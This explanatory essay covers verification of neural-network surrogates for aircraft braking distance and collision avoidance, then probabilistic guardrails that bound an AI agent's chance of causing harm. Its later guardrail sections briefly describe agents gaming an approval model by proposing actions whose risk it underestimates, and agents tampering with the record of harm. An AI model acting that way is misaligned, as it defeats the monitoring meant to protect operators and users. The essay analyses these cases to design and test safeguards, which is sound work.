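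The loop also needs a fast reference function, because a thousand rounds with up to 2,000 evaluations each add up to as many as 2 million evaluations. Bemporad's controller takes a fraction of a millisecond per evaluation, but a simulation that takes a minute would need almost four years for all 2 million.

An exact search is possible if the engineer knows the reference function's equations. *Scaling Mixed-Integer Programming for Certification of Neural Network Controllers Using Bounds Tightening* (2024) writes both the network and a controller with known equations as constraints in one mixed integer programme and maximises the difference between them. Even if the engineer stops the solver early, it usually provides an upper limit on the worst-case error. This doesn't work for a black-box simulation, which gives outputs but no equations.

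### Bounding a braking-distance network box by box

For a black-box reference function that is monotone, Ducoffe describes a check that needs only its values at the corners of boxes. On a box from *y* to *y*′, the reference function lies between *f*(*y*) and *f*(*y*′). If verification software proves that the network's output on the box stays between *L* and *U*, then

*L* − *f*(*y*′) ≤ *g*(*x*) − *f*(*x*) ≤ *U* − *f*(*y*).

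The network cannot underestimate anywhere in the box if *L* is at least *f*(*y*′). The network need not be monotone, because *L* is a lower bound on its output for every input in the box.

To see how the software finds *L*, we return to the aircraft that needs *v*²/4 metres to stop and take the box from 50 to 60 metres per second. The distance at the upper end is 900 metres, so *L* must be at least 900. Suppose that on this box the network computes

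*g*(*v*) = 900 + 20·ReLU(*v* − 50) − 20·ReLU(*v* − 55).

Its output rises from 900 at 50 to 1,000 at 55 and then stays there, so it meets the requirement. The simplest proof method tracks a range for each unit. The first ReLU lies between 0 and 10 and the second between 0 and 5, so *L* = 900 + 0 − 100 = 800. This bound is too low to prove that the network meets the requirement, because the method combines the first unit's lowest value with the second unit's highest, and these occur at opposite ends of the box.

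Linear bounds keep track of this connection. On the box, the first unit equals *v* − 50. The second is never above the straight line between its values at the two ends, which is (*v* − 50)/2. Therefore

*g*(*v*) ≥ 900 + 20(*v* − 50) − 10(*v* − 50) = 900 + 10(*v* − 50) ≥ 900,

and the box passes. With many layers, some programs carry such lines forward from the input. The CROWN method works backwards from the output and replaces each layer by its bounds in turn. To draw the lines, it first needs a range for the input of every nonlinear unit, which a forward pass can supply.

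When the bounds are still too loose, the software splits the box and recomputes them on each part. In the example, splitting at 55 is enough, even with the simple ranges. In the lower half the second unit is zero, so *L* is 900. In the upper half the first unit is at least 5 and the second at most 5, so *L* is again 900.

Linear bounds work with any common activation function, including the S-shaped ones that few exact methods support. They are also fast. Ducoffe compares them with an exact method on three collision-avoidance networks and 304,000 boxes, where the aim was to prove that small changes in input do not change the decision. Linear bounds proved this for 70% to 84% of the boxes in 7 to 15 minutes, while the exact method took between 4 hours 20 minutes and 198 hours. An engineer can therefore run linear bounds first and use the exact method only on the remaining boxes.

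### Why an accurate network fails the check

Ducoffe points out that splitting the boxes requires no extra runs of the reference function, but without them splitting improves only the bounds on the network. A perfect surrogate returns 625 metres at 50 metres per second, and the requirement for the box from 50 to 60 is 900 metres. However often the software splits this box, the surrogate must still reach 900 metres in the lowest part, so even a perfect one fails by 275 metres. One more run of the reference function, at 55 metres per second, gives 756.25 metres and reduces the largest apparent shortfall to 143.75 metres.

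Every network that passes the check therefore lies at or above the same step function as a network trained on majoring points for those boxes, so free training still loses accuracy when the grid is coarse.

The bounds can also show that a surrogate overestimates by more than necessary. Ducoffe describes the braking-distance network in her example as highly conservative and suggests using formal methods to tighten it. For instance, if the bounds prove that *g* − *f* is at least 50 metres in every box, the engineer can subtract 50 metres from every prediction and keep the guarantee.

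### Repairing a network that fails

Francobaldi and Lombardi (2025) observe in *SMLE* that verification after training does not show how to correct a model that fails. As with the monotone network, the engineer can add the largest shortfall to every prediction, but if only one box fails badly, this raises predictions in the other boxes more than necessary.

A network can also be trained to be easier to verify. Ducoffe's slides on the DECOMON library show a loss that combines the usual error with computed bounds on the network's output over a box of inputs. Training then pushes those bounds towards the required range.

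Francobaldi and Lombardi instead change the network's design. Their model computes a set of intermediate values, clips each one between two limits that are simple functions of the input, and combines the results in a linear output layer. To prove a property, the software only has to consider the output layer and every combination of values within the limits, so the rest of the network can be arbitrarily complex. The method handles properties such as "if the speed is between 50 and 60, the output is at least 900". An overestimating surrogate would need one such property for each box.

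During training, the algorithm searches for a violation and then makes the smallest change to the output layer that removes the violations it has collected. If the last search finds none, the property holds for every input it covers, apart from rounding errors, which Francobaldi and Lombardi leave for future work. If the algorithm reaches its iteration limit first, the property is not guaranteed. In their tests, models trained this way were slightly less accurate than models whose predictions are corrected afterwards, but they don't need that extra step.

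### Checking exactly whether a network is monotone

A braking-distance network may need to do more than overestimate. It could overestimate the distance for every landing and still predict a shorter distance on an icy runway than on a wet one. A crew choosing between the two might then pick the icy one. Vidot maps such reversals using an exact search, which Ducoffe and colleagues also use.

The solver uses two copies of the network. The first receives a case *x*, and the second receives a case *x*′ that is at least as severe in the selected inputs, such as the state of the runway, and identical in the others. The solver maximises *g*(*x*) − *g*(*x*′). If the maximum is zero or less, the network never predicts a shorter distance for the more severe case. This comparison also works for inputs with only a few possible values, where the slope of the output, which earlier methods examined, has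 no meaning.

The solver can do this exactly because a ReLU unit is either on or off. If *t* is the unit's input and *h* its output, four linear constraints and a variable *z* that must be 0 or 1 describe it completely:

*h* ≥ 0, *h* ≥ *t*, *h* ≤ *Mz*, *h* ≤ *t* + *M*(1 − *z*),

where *M* is a number that *t* cannot exceed in size. Setting *z* = 1 forces *h* = *t*, and *z* = 0 forces *h* = 0. Everything else in the network is already linear.

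Two copies of a network with 50 ReLU units have 2¹⁰⁰ combinations of on and off units. A solver can rule out most of them in large groups, but the running time can grow exponentially with the size of the network. For the braking-distance network, Ducoffe reports that the commercial solver Gurobi finished in under ten hours on a laptop. The encoding is exact only for piecewise-linear activation functions. *Certified Monotonic Neural Networks* extends the method to smooth activation functions by bounding them with piecewise-linear ones, which makes the check conservative instead of exact.

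Computer scientists call monotonicity a hypersafety property because it compares two runs of the same program, while overestimation concerns one run. The tutorial *(Hyper)Safety Certification of Neural Network Surrogates for Aircraft Braking Distance Estimation* covers both kinds of property with abstract interpretation, the family of methods that includes linear bounds.

### Collision avoidance has no safe side

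These bounds help little when overestimates and underestimates are both dangerous. ACAS Xu and related systems store a table of scores, one for each possible advisory, such as "climb" or "turn left", in each type of encounter. Julian and Kochenderfer compute an advisory's score by adding its immediate reward to the discounted average of the best scores available a second later, and they update all the scores repeatedly until they converge. The rewards penalise near collisions, unnecessary alerts and changes of direction. In flight, the system issues the advisory with the highest score.

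Suppose climbing scores 10 and descending scores 9. The aircraft will descend if a network raises the score for descending to 11 or lowers the score for climbing to 8. Raising all the scores by the same amount does not change the choice. If no score is wrong by more than *e*, the choice is certain to stay the same only where the best score leads the second-best by more than 2*e*. Near the boundary between two advisories, where their scores are almost equal, a tiny error can change the choice.

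Julian and Kochenderfer use an asymmetric loss that penalises errors more heavily when they score the best advisory too low or another advisory too high. With their settings and nine advisories, the penalty is 640 for scoring the best advisory 1 too low, 80 for scoring another 1 too high, and 1 for an error of 1 in a harmless direction. Even so, their networks for vertical manoeuvres matched the table's advisory only 94.9% of the time.

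Aircraft may still pass at a safe distance when a network's advisory differs from the table's. Julian and Kochenderfer therefore bound the networks' outputs and follow every way an encounter could develop within assumed limits on how the aircraft manoeuvre. For two simplified systems, they prove that no such path leads to a near collision, defined as less than 100 feet of vertical and 500 feet of horizontal separation. The proof doesn't require the networks to agree with the table, but it depends on the assumed limits and, in the vertical case, covers only intruders in level flight.

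### Safety Nets: storing the network's mistakes

If the table itself is the accepted standard, the engineer can require the network to match it exactly and can store every exception. *Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System*, published in 2021, introduced this combination, which later researchers call a Safety Net. The software returns the stored advisory if the current input is in the list of exceptions, and otherwise uses the network.

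This guarantee doesn't depend on the network's accuracy, since a poor network only makes the list longer. The engineer can train and test on the same data because the network only has to compress a finite table, not predict anything outside it.

In *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026) built Safety Nets for HCAS and VCAS, open-source versions of the horizontal and vertical systems. They compared networks of many sizes and found that three to five hidden layers of 50 to 100 units each gave the smallest lists. Training the network to choose the right advisory worked better than training it to reproduce the scores.

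| | Horizontal (HCAS) | Vertical (VCAS) |
|---|---|---|
| Networks | 40 | 9 |
| Grid points | 2.15 million | 36.5 million |
| Grid points the networks get right | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Size of the networks | 3.22 MiB | 1.44 MiB |
| Size of the list of exceptions | 1.54 MiB | 221.40 MiB |
| Total size | 4.76 MiB | 222.83 MiB |

Christensen and colleagues compare these totals with the 4,096 MiB that they say ACAS X needs as a table (one MiB is about 1.05 million bytes). The horizontal Safety Net is about 860 times smaller, and the vertical one is 18 times smaller. Each decision took less than a tenth of a millisecond on a workstation, and the system makes only one decision per second.

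However, the comparison greatly overstates the saving, because 4,096 MiB is the size of the full system, while the Safety Nets cover much smaller tables and return only the advisory, not the scores. An ordinary array with one byte per grid point would give exactly the same advisories in about 2 MiB for the horizontal system and 35 MiB for the vertical one, which is less than the corresponding Safety Nets take. Christensen and colleagues estimate that a more compact list would reduce the vertical total to about 20 MiB, but an array with half a byte per point, enough to distinguish nine advisories, would take 17 MiB.

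Discarding the scores also causes a problem when there are several intruders. Julian and Kochenderfer note that ACAS X uses the scores to choose an advisory in that case, and the single best advisory for each intruder does not contain enough information to do so.

The guarantee also covers only the grid points, and in flight the software rounds each input to the nearest one. The horizontal grid has a point every 9 degrees of bearing, so rounding can change the bearing by up to 4.5 degrees. For an intruder 10,000 feet away, a 4.5-degree change shifts the assumed position by about 785 feet, more than the 500 feet that define a near collision. The original systems instead interpolate between the scores at neighbouring grid points.

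The 2021 version covers the space between grid points. It divides the inputs into boxes and uses linear bounds, then exact solvers where necessary, to check that the network's advisories agree with the table throughout each box. It stores the boxes where it can't prove agreement. But the study covered only one moment of the encounter and one speed for each aircraft, and even that took 304,000 boxes.

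The same method could be used for a table of stopping distances, with a shorter list of exceptions, because only underestimates would need an entry. An ordinary network might underestimate at a third or half of the grid points, so the engineer would first shift its predictions upwards and then store the few underestimates that remained. A larger shift would shorten the list but make the other predictions overestimate by more.

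Safety Nets may become worthwhile for larger tables. Christensen and colleagues estimate that the full ACAS Xu table has about 1.2 billion states in each part, compared with 53,792 in each part of the horizontal system they tested. At one byte per state, an array would take 1.2 billion bytes for each part. The full table also varies the speeds of both aircraft, so each exception in the compact format would take 21 bytes to hold five inputs and an advisory. A network that was wrong on 0.35% of the states would need about 88 million bytes of exceptions for each part. But the full table also distinguishes many more advisories, so a network of practical size may make more mistakes.

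## An upper bound on the probability that an AI system's action causes harm

The methods described so far compare a surrogate with a reference function that engineers can run or read from a table. The problem is harder when an AI agent proposes to delete files or transfer money. The surrogate must then overestimate the probability that this particular action causes harm, and no simulation returns the true value of that probability.

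*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) proposes a guardrail, a program that checks each action before the agent carries it out. The guardrail computes an upper bound on the probability that the action causes harm and rejects the action if the bound exceeds a threshold. *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail* (Bengio, 2024) argues for checking each action because tests before release are only spot checks.

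### Why an average can understate the danger

The guardrail starts with a set of hypotheses about how the world works. Each one assigns a probability to every series of observations and a probability of harm to every action in every context. Each hypothesis has a prior probability before any data arrive. Its posterior probability is proportional to the prior multiplied by the probability the hypothesis assigned to the data.

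The obvious way to estimate the probability of harm is to average over all hypotheses, weighted by their posteriors. Bengio and colleagues illustrate how this can fail by imagining a committee of equally wise people, one of whom has the correct theory. If that member expects harm and most of the others do not, the average is too low. The highest estimate on the committee cannot be too low, because it is at least as high as the correct member's. But for almost any action, some conceivable theory predicts disaster, so the guardrail has to ignore theories that the data make implausible.

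Suppose an agent asks to run a clean-up command on a company's server. Harm here means the permanent loss of customer data, and the operator rejects any action with a probability of harm above 5%. Three hypotheses started with equal priors, and the evidence has since favoured the first.

| Hypothesis | Posterior | Probability of harm | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: the folder holds only temporary files | 0.70 | 0.01 | 0.007 |
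| B: some of the files are still in use | 0.25 | 0.02 | 0.005 |
| C: the folder holds the only copy of the database | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.030 |

The products add up to an average of 4.2%, so a guardrail that uses the average allows the command. If C is true, the probability of harm is 60%, about 14 times as high. Over many decisions of this kind, 4.2% would end in harm if the posteriors are right on the whole. But this operator has one server, and if C is true, every such command on it is dangerous.

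Bengio and colleagues give two cautious rules. The rule for independent data selects the hypothesis with the largest product of posterior probability and probability of harm, then uses that hypothesis's probability of harm as the bound. In this example the rule selects hypothesis C, so the bound is 60% and the guardrail rejects the command.

The rule for dependent data ranks the hypotheses by posterior. It keeps each hypothesis whose share of the combined posterior of itself and all those ranked above it is at least α. The bound is the highest probability of harm among the hypotheses kept. The shares are 1 for A, 0.26 for B and 0.05 for C. If α is 0.01, the rule keeps all three and the bound is again 60%. If α is 0.1, the rule excludes C, the bound drops to 2% and the guardrail allows the command. That bound is even lower than the average, so the choice of α matters a great deal.

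### The result for independent data

The first theorem assumes that the observations are independent draws from the distribution given by the true hypothesis. The set of hypotheses may be finite or countably infinite. It must include the true hypothesis with a prior above zero, and each hypothesis must predict a different distribution of observations. The posterior of the true hypothesis then tends to 1, so after enough observations the true hypothesis becomes and remains the most probable one.

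From that point on, the bound is safe. Let *p* be a hypothesis's posterior and *h* its probability of harm, with a star for the true hypothesis and a tilde for the one with the largest product. Then

*p*\* · *h̃* ≥ *p̃* · *h̃* ≥ *p*\* · *h*\*.

The left inequality holds because the true hypothesis has the highest posterior, and the right one because *p̃* · *h̃* is the largest product. Dividing by *p*\* gives *h̃* ≥ *h*\*.

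The theorem gives no figure for how many observations this takes, so an engineer cannot tell whether the guarantee applies yet. The number depends on how much the hypotheses' predictions differ. Suppose a warning light comes on in 50% of cases, but the figure is 60% under a rival hypothesis. If the true hypothesis and the rival start out equally probable, it takes about 340 observations on average for the true one to become 1,000 times as probable as the rival. If the rival's figure is 51%, it takes about 34,500.

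The condition that no two hypotheses predict the same observations matters because the data may not reveal harm. Suppose two hypotheses predict the same observations, but the probability of harm is 35% under the true one and 20% under the other. No data can change the odds between them. If the prior favours the wrong one by two to one, its probability multiplied by its probability of harm is 0.133, against 0.117 for the true one, so the rule always returns 20%, which is below the true probability of harm.

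The same rule can be far too cautious about safe actions. Suppose the true probability of harm is one in a million, and a rival hypothesis with a posterior of one in 100,000 gives a 50% probability of harm. The rival has the larger product of posterior and probability of harm, so the bound is 50%.

### The result for dependent data

An agent's observations are not independent, because its actions affect what it observes next. The posterior probability of the true hypothesis may therefore never approach 1, but it is unlikely to fall very far.

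Suppose a coin is fair, the only rival hypothesis puts heads at 80%, and both hypotheses start with probability one half. Heads lowers the posterior of the true hypothesis to 0.385, and tails raises it to 0.714. The reciprocals are 2.6 and 1.4, and since the coin is fair, their expected value is 2, the same as before the toss. Bengio and colleagues prove that the expected reciprocal never rises, whatever the hypotheses, and compare the reciprocal to the price of a stock on which no buyer can expect a profit. If the price had a chance greater than δ of ever reaching 1/δ times its starting value, a buyer could buy at the start, sell when the price reached that level, and profit on average. So with probability at least 1 − δ, the posterior of the true hypothesis never falls below δ times its prior.

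With a prior of one third and δ = 5%, this floor is about 0.017. If α is below the floor, the true hypothesis always passes the plausibility test, because the combined posterior in the test is at most 1. The highest probability of harm among the hypotheses that pass is therefore at least the true probability. This holds for all actions at all times simultaneously, so the 5% risk covers the agent's entire run and does not build up with each decision.

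In the server example, α = 0.01 is low enough for this 95% guarantee. With α = 0.1, the guarantee drops below 70%. A weaker version of the theorem omits the plausibility test and divides the largest product by δ times the prior of the truth. In the example this gives 1.8, which is useless as a bound because no probability exceeds 1.

### The true hypothesis needs a prior above zero

Both theorems fail if the true hypothesis is missing from the set. If the probability of harm is 1% under every listed hypothesis but is actually 30%, the bound stays at 1% however much data the agent collects. The posterior may also never settle. Bengio and colleagues describe a fair coin with two hypotheses that are wrong by equal amounts in opposite directions, such as 60% and 40% heads. The posterior of each hypothesis repeatedly comes arbitrarily close to both 0 and 1.

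A tiny prior on the true hypothesis is also a problem, because the engineer has to choose α below δ times that prior without knowing which hypothesis is true. With a million equally likely hypotheses and δ = 5%, α must be below 5 × 10⁻⁸. A hypothesis can then determine the bound until the data reduce its share of the combined posterior to less than one in 20 million.

*A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary*, a forum essay, objects that this assumption restates the problem. Knowing that the set contains the truth requires verifying that the system's model of the world is adequate wherever harm is possible, which is most of what a safety guarantee is supposed to establish. Monotonicity is also an assumption about an unknown function, but the physics of braking supports it. Engineers have no comparable grounds for assuming that a list of hypotheses about the open world is complete.

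The bound also has an approximate version for some cases where the truth is not among the listed hypotheses, so the essay's claim that there is none is slightly too strong. Suppose a listed hypothesis predicts at least as much harm as the truth and always gives the data at least 1/*k* of their true probability. The argument for dependent data then still works if α is below δ/*k* times that hypothesis's prior. However, *k* usually grows with every observation, so this helps only in short runs or when the hypothesis is almost exact.

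### The exploding bandit

In the 2025 version of their paper, Bengio and colleagues test the guardrails on a game small enough for exact calculation. An agent chooses among ten actions up to 25 times. Each action has some of ten possible features, and its reward is the number of those features that appear on a hidden list, plus random noise. If a single reward exceeds a limit, the game explodes and the episode ends, so the actions that tend to earn the most reward are also the most dangerous. There are 1,024 possible hidden lists, all equally likely at the start.

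They ran 10,000 episodes and compared the cautious rules with the average and with a "cheating" guardrail that uses the true probability of harm. At strict thresholds, the average led to no explosions and the cheating guardrail to almost none. At a threshold of 10%, even the cheating guardrail allowed many. The cause is accumulated risk rather than estimation error, since 25 actions with a 10% risk each have a 93% chance of causing an explosion. Limiting the risk for the whole episode to 5% would require a threshold of about 0.2% per action.

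The performance of the rule for dependent data depended heavily on α. With α near 0, it rejected almost every action, even at the looser thresholds, and earned little reward. With α near 1, it rejected few actions, and explosions were frequent. At values in between, it did about as well as averaging, sometimes better and sometimes worse on both reward and explosions. The rule for independent data, whose assumptions the game violates, was about as restrictive as the other rule with a low α. The game therefore provides no evidence that searching for a cautious hypothesis works better than averaging.

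Bengio and colleagues plot explosions and rewards but do not report how often guardrails refuse needlessly. The cheating guardrail never does, so the drop in reward from that guardrail to another indirectly measures the reward lost to needless refusals.

They also let an agent act at random without a guardrail and checked how often the bound for dependent data was at least as high as the true probability of harm. For larger values of α, it was high enough much more often than the theorem guarantees, but with 1,024 equal priors the theorem guarantees nothing once α exceeds about 0.001. When the true probability of harm was 50%, a large α usually gave a bound that was too low, so the good overall results came from less dangerous actions.

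### Objections and replies

The game has ten features, but with 50 there would be about 10¹⁵ hypotheses, and a realistic model of the world needs far more. Bengio and colleagues propose training a neural network to estimate posteriors directly and finding cautious hypotheses by sampling. They admit that finding every hypothesis that passes the plausibility test is much harder than estimating the posterior. In a forum post also called *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, one co-author says that obtaining the posterior is the hard part and describes the goal as "a safety case involving proofs".

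A network that estimates the bound is a surrogate and can err on the unsafe side. Calibrating it on typical actions would not be enough, because an agent that learns which actions get approved may start proposing those whose risk the network underestimates. Bengio and colleagues list this as an open problem.

A second objection concerns the meaning of harm. The data must contain information about harm, but the developer doesn't have to write a complete rule for what counts as harm. Bengio and colleagues suggest describing harm in ordinary language and treating each possible interpretation as part of a hypothesis, so that the bound covers the worst plausible interpretation.

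They also consider an agent that tampers with the record of harm. While the record is accurate, "harm occurred" and "the record shows harm" predict the same data, so the data cannot favour either, and both pass the plausibility test if α is small enough. If the "harm occurred" hypothesis counts tampering as harm, the guardrail can reject the first attempt to tamper. If an attempt succeeds, the false record becomes evidence for the wrong hypothesis, "the record shows harm".

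The bound may also block harmless actions, because some simple hypotheses that treat them as harmful fit any amount of data. Bengio and colleagues suggest addressing this with a mentor who demonstrates safe behaviour. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (2026) describes a related agent that hands control to a trusted mentor when its own plan looks risky. The agent's average shortfall against the best mentor shrinks towards zero over time, and its own plans never trigger any event with a short enough description before a mentor has done so. The paper proves these results for an idealised agent and leaves a version that a computer could run for future work.

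### Guardrails since 2025

Recent work on practical guardrails no longer involves searching for a cautious hypothesis. LawZero, a research organisation where Bengio works, expects its planned Scientist AI to provide guardrails for agents. The immediate goal is a tool that can be attached to existing models, according to The Logic's *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI*.

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes a guardrail for this system. A single predictor approximates the posterior average, and the guardrail compares the odds of harm with and without the proposed output. In the server example, suppose the chance of losing the data is 0.1% if the command does not run. Running it raises the averaged probability to 4.2%, which multiplies the odds by about 44. A guardrail that allows at most a tenfold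 rise in the odds would reject the command, even though 4.2% is below the operator's 5% threshold. If the chance of loss without the command were 3%, the rise to 4.2% would multiply the odds by only 1.4, and the guardrail would allow the command.

Bengio, Richardson and colleagues answer the objection that exact posteriors are infeasible to compute by saying that conservative margins, and withholding uncertain answers, can account for approximation errors. Their main theorem concerns a different danger, that training produces a predictor whose errors combine across many questions to cause harm. The theorem measures harm under the posterior rather than the true hypothesis, and it does not cover mistakes caused by too little data or computing power. They let the designers choose the harmful event, and they state what preparing the training data must achieve but give no complete algorithm for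 it.

*DreamGuard* (2026) presents a guardrail for language-model agents. The guardrail uses a learned model to predict how the agent's situation will develop and to score the risk of each proposed action, then applies a calibrated rule to block or allow the action. The theorems above do not apply to this guardrail because it does not take a maximum over plausible hypotheses.

### One failure rate for a whole domain

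Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, propose to certify an AI system before anyone deploys it. A public authority first sets an acceptable failure rate and a domain of inputs. The developer then computes a statistical upper bound on the system's failure rate in that domain, and the system passes if the bound does not exceed the acceptable rate. For an image classifier, the calculation has four steps:

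1. Draw random images from one category, such as pedestrians, and keep those that the system classifies correctly.
2. Alter each image at random many times, within set limits, and record the system's highest confidence in a wrong answer each time.
3. Check that these values follow a bell curve, transforming them if necessary, and use the curve to estimate how often an alteration would cause a failure.
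4. Average the estimates over all images and add a margin from Hoeffding's inequality.

The developer needs no access to the system's internal workings, and an outside body can repeat the test. Levy and Perl report that, on collision-avoidance networks with 300 neurons, the estimates were within 1% of the exact values and took less than 16 minutes, while the exact method took hours.

Their case study is an emergency braking system with an acceptable rate of 10⁻⁹ failures per hour, divided among glare, scratched lenses and sensor noise. They report no measurements, and the method probably could not reach this target. Reducing Hoeffding's margin to 10⁻⁹ with 99% confidence takes about 2.3 × 10¹⁸ images, or some 73,000 years at a million images per second. Counting failures directly would take 4.6 billion images, even if it found none. The bell curve is also doubtful at this level, because a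 probability of 10⁻⁹ corresponds to six standard deviations from the mean, where an ordinary sample has no values to check the fit against. A margin of one percentage point takes only about 23,000 images.

Like other tests on random samples, the method can miss a narrow region of dangerous inputs, as Levy and Perl acknowledge. It also treats failures as random events, so it does not cover an attacker who searches for them.

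Even a valid certificate gives the same number for every action. Suppose it shows that the server agent loses data in at most one of 10,000 tasks of a stated kind. The operator would see the same figure before a harmless command as before one that deletes the only copy of the database. The Bayesian bound can differ between the two commands, but only if one of its hypotheses is that the folder holds that copy. The certificate requires no hypotheses about the folder, but its figure applies only if future tasks resemble the test tasks.
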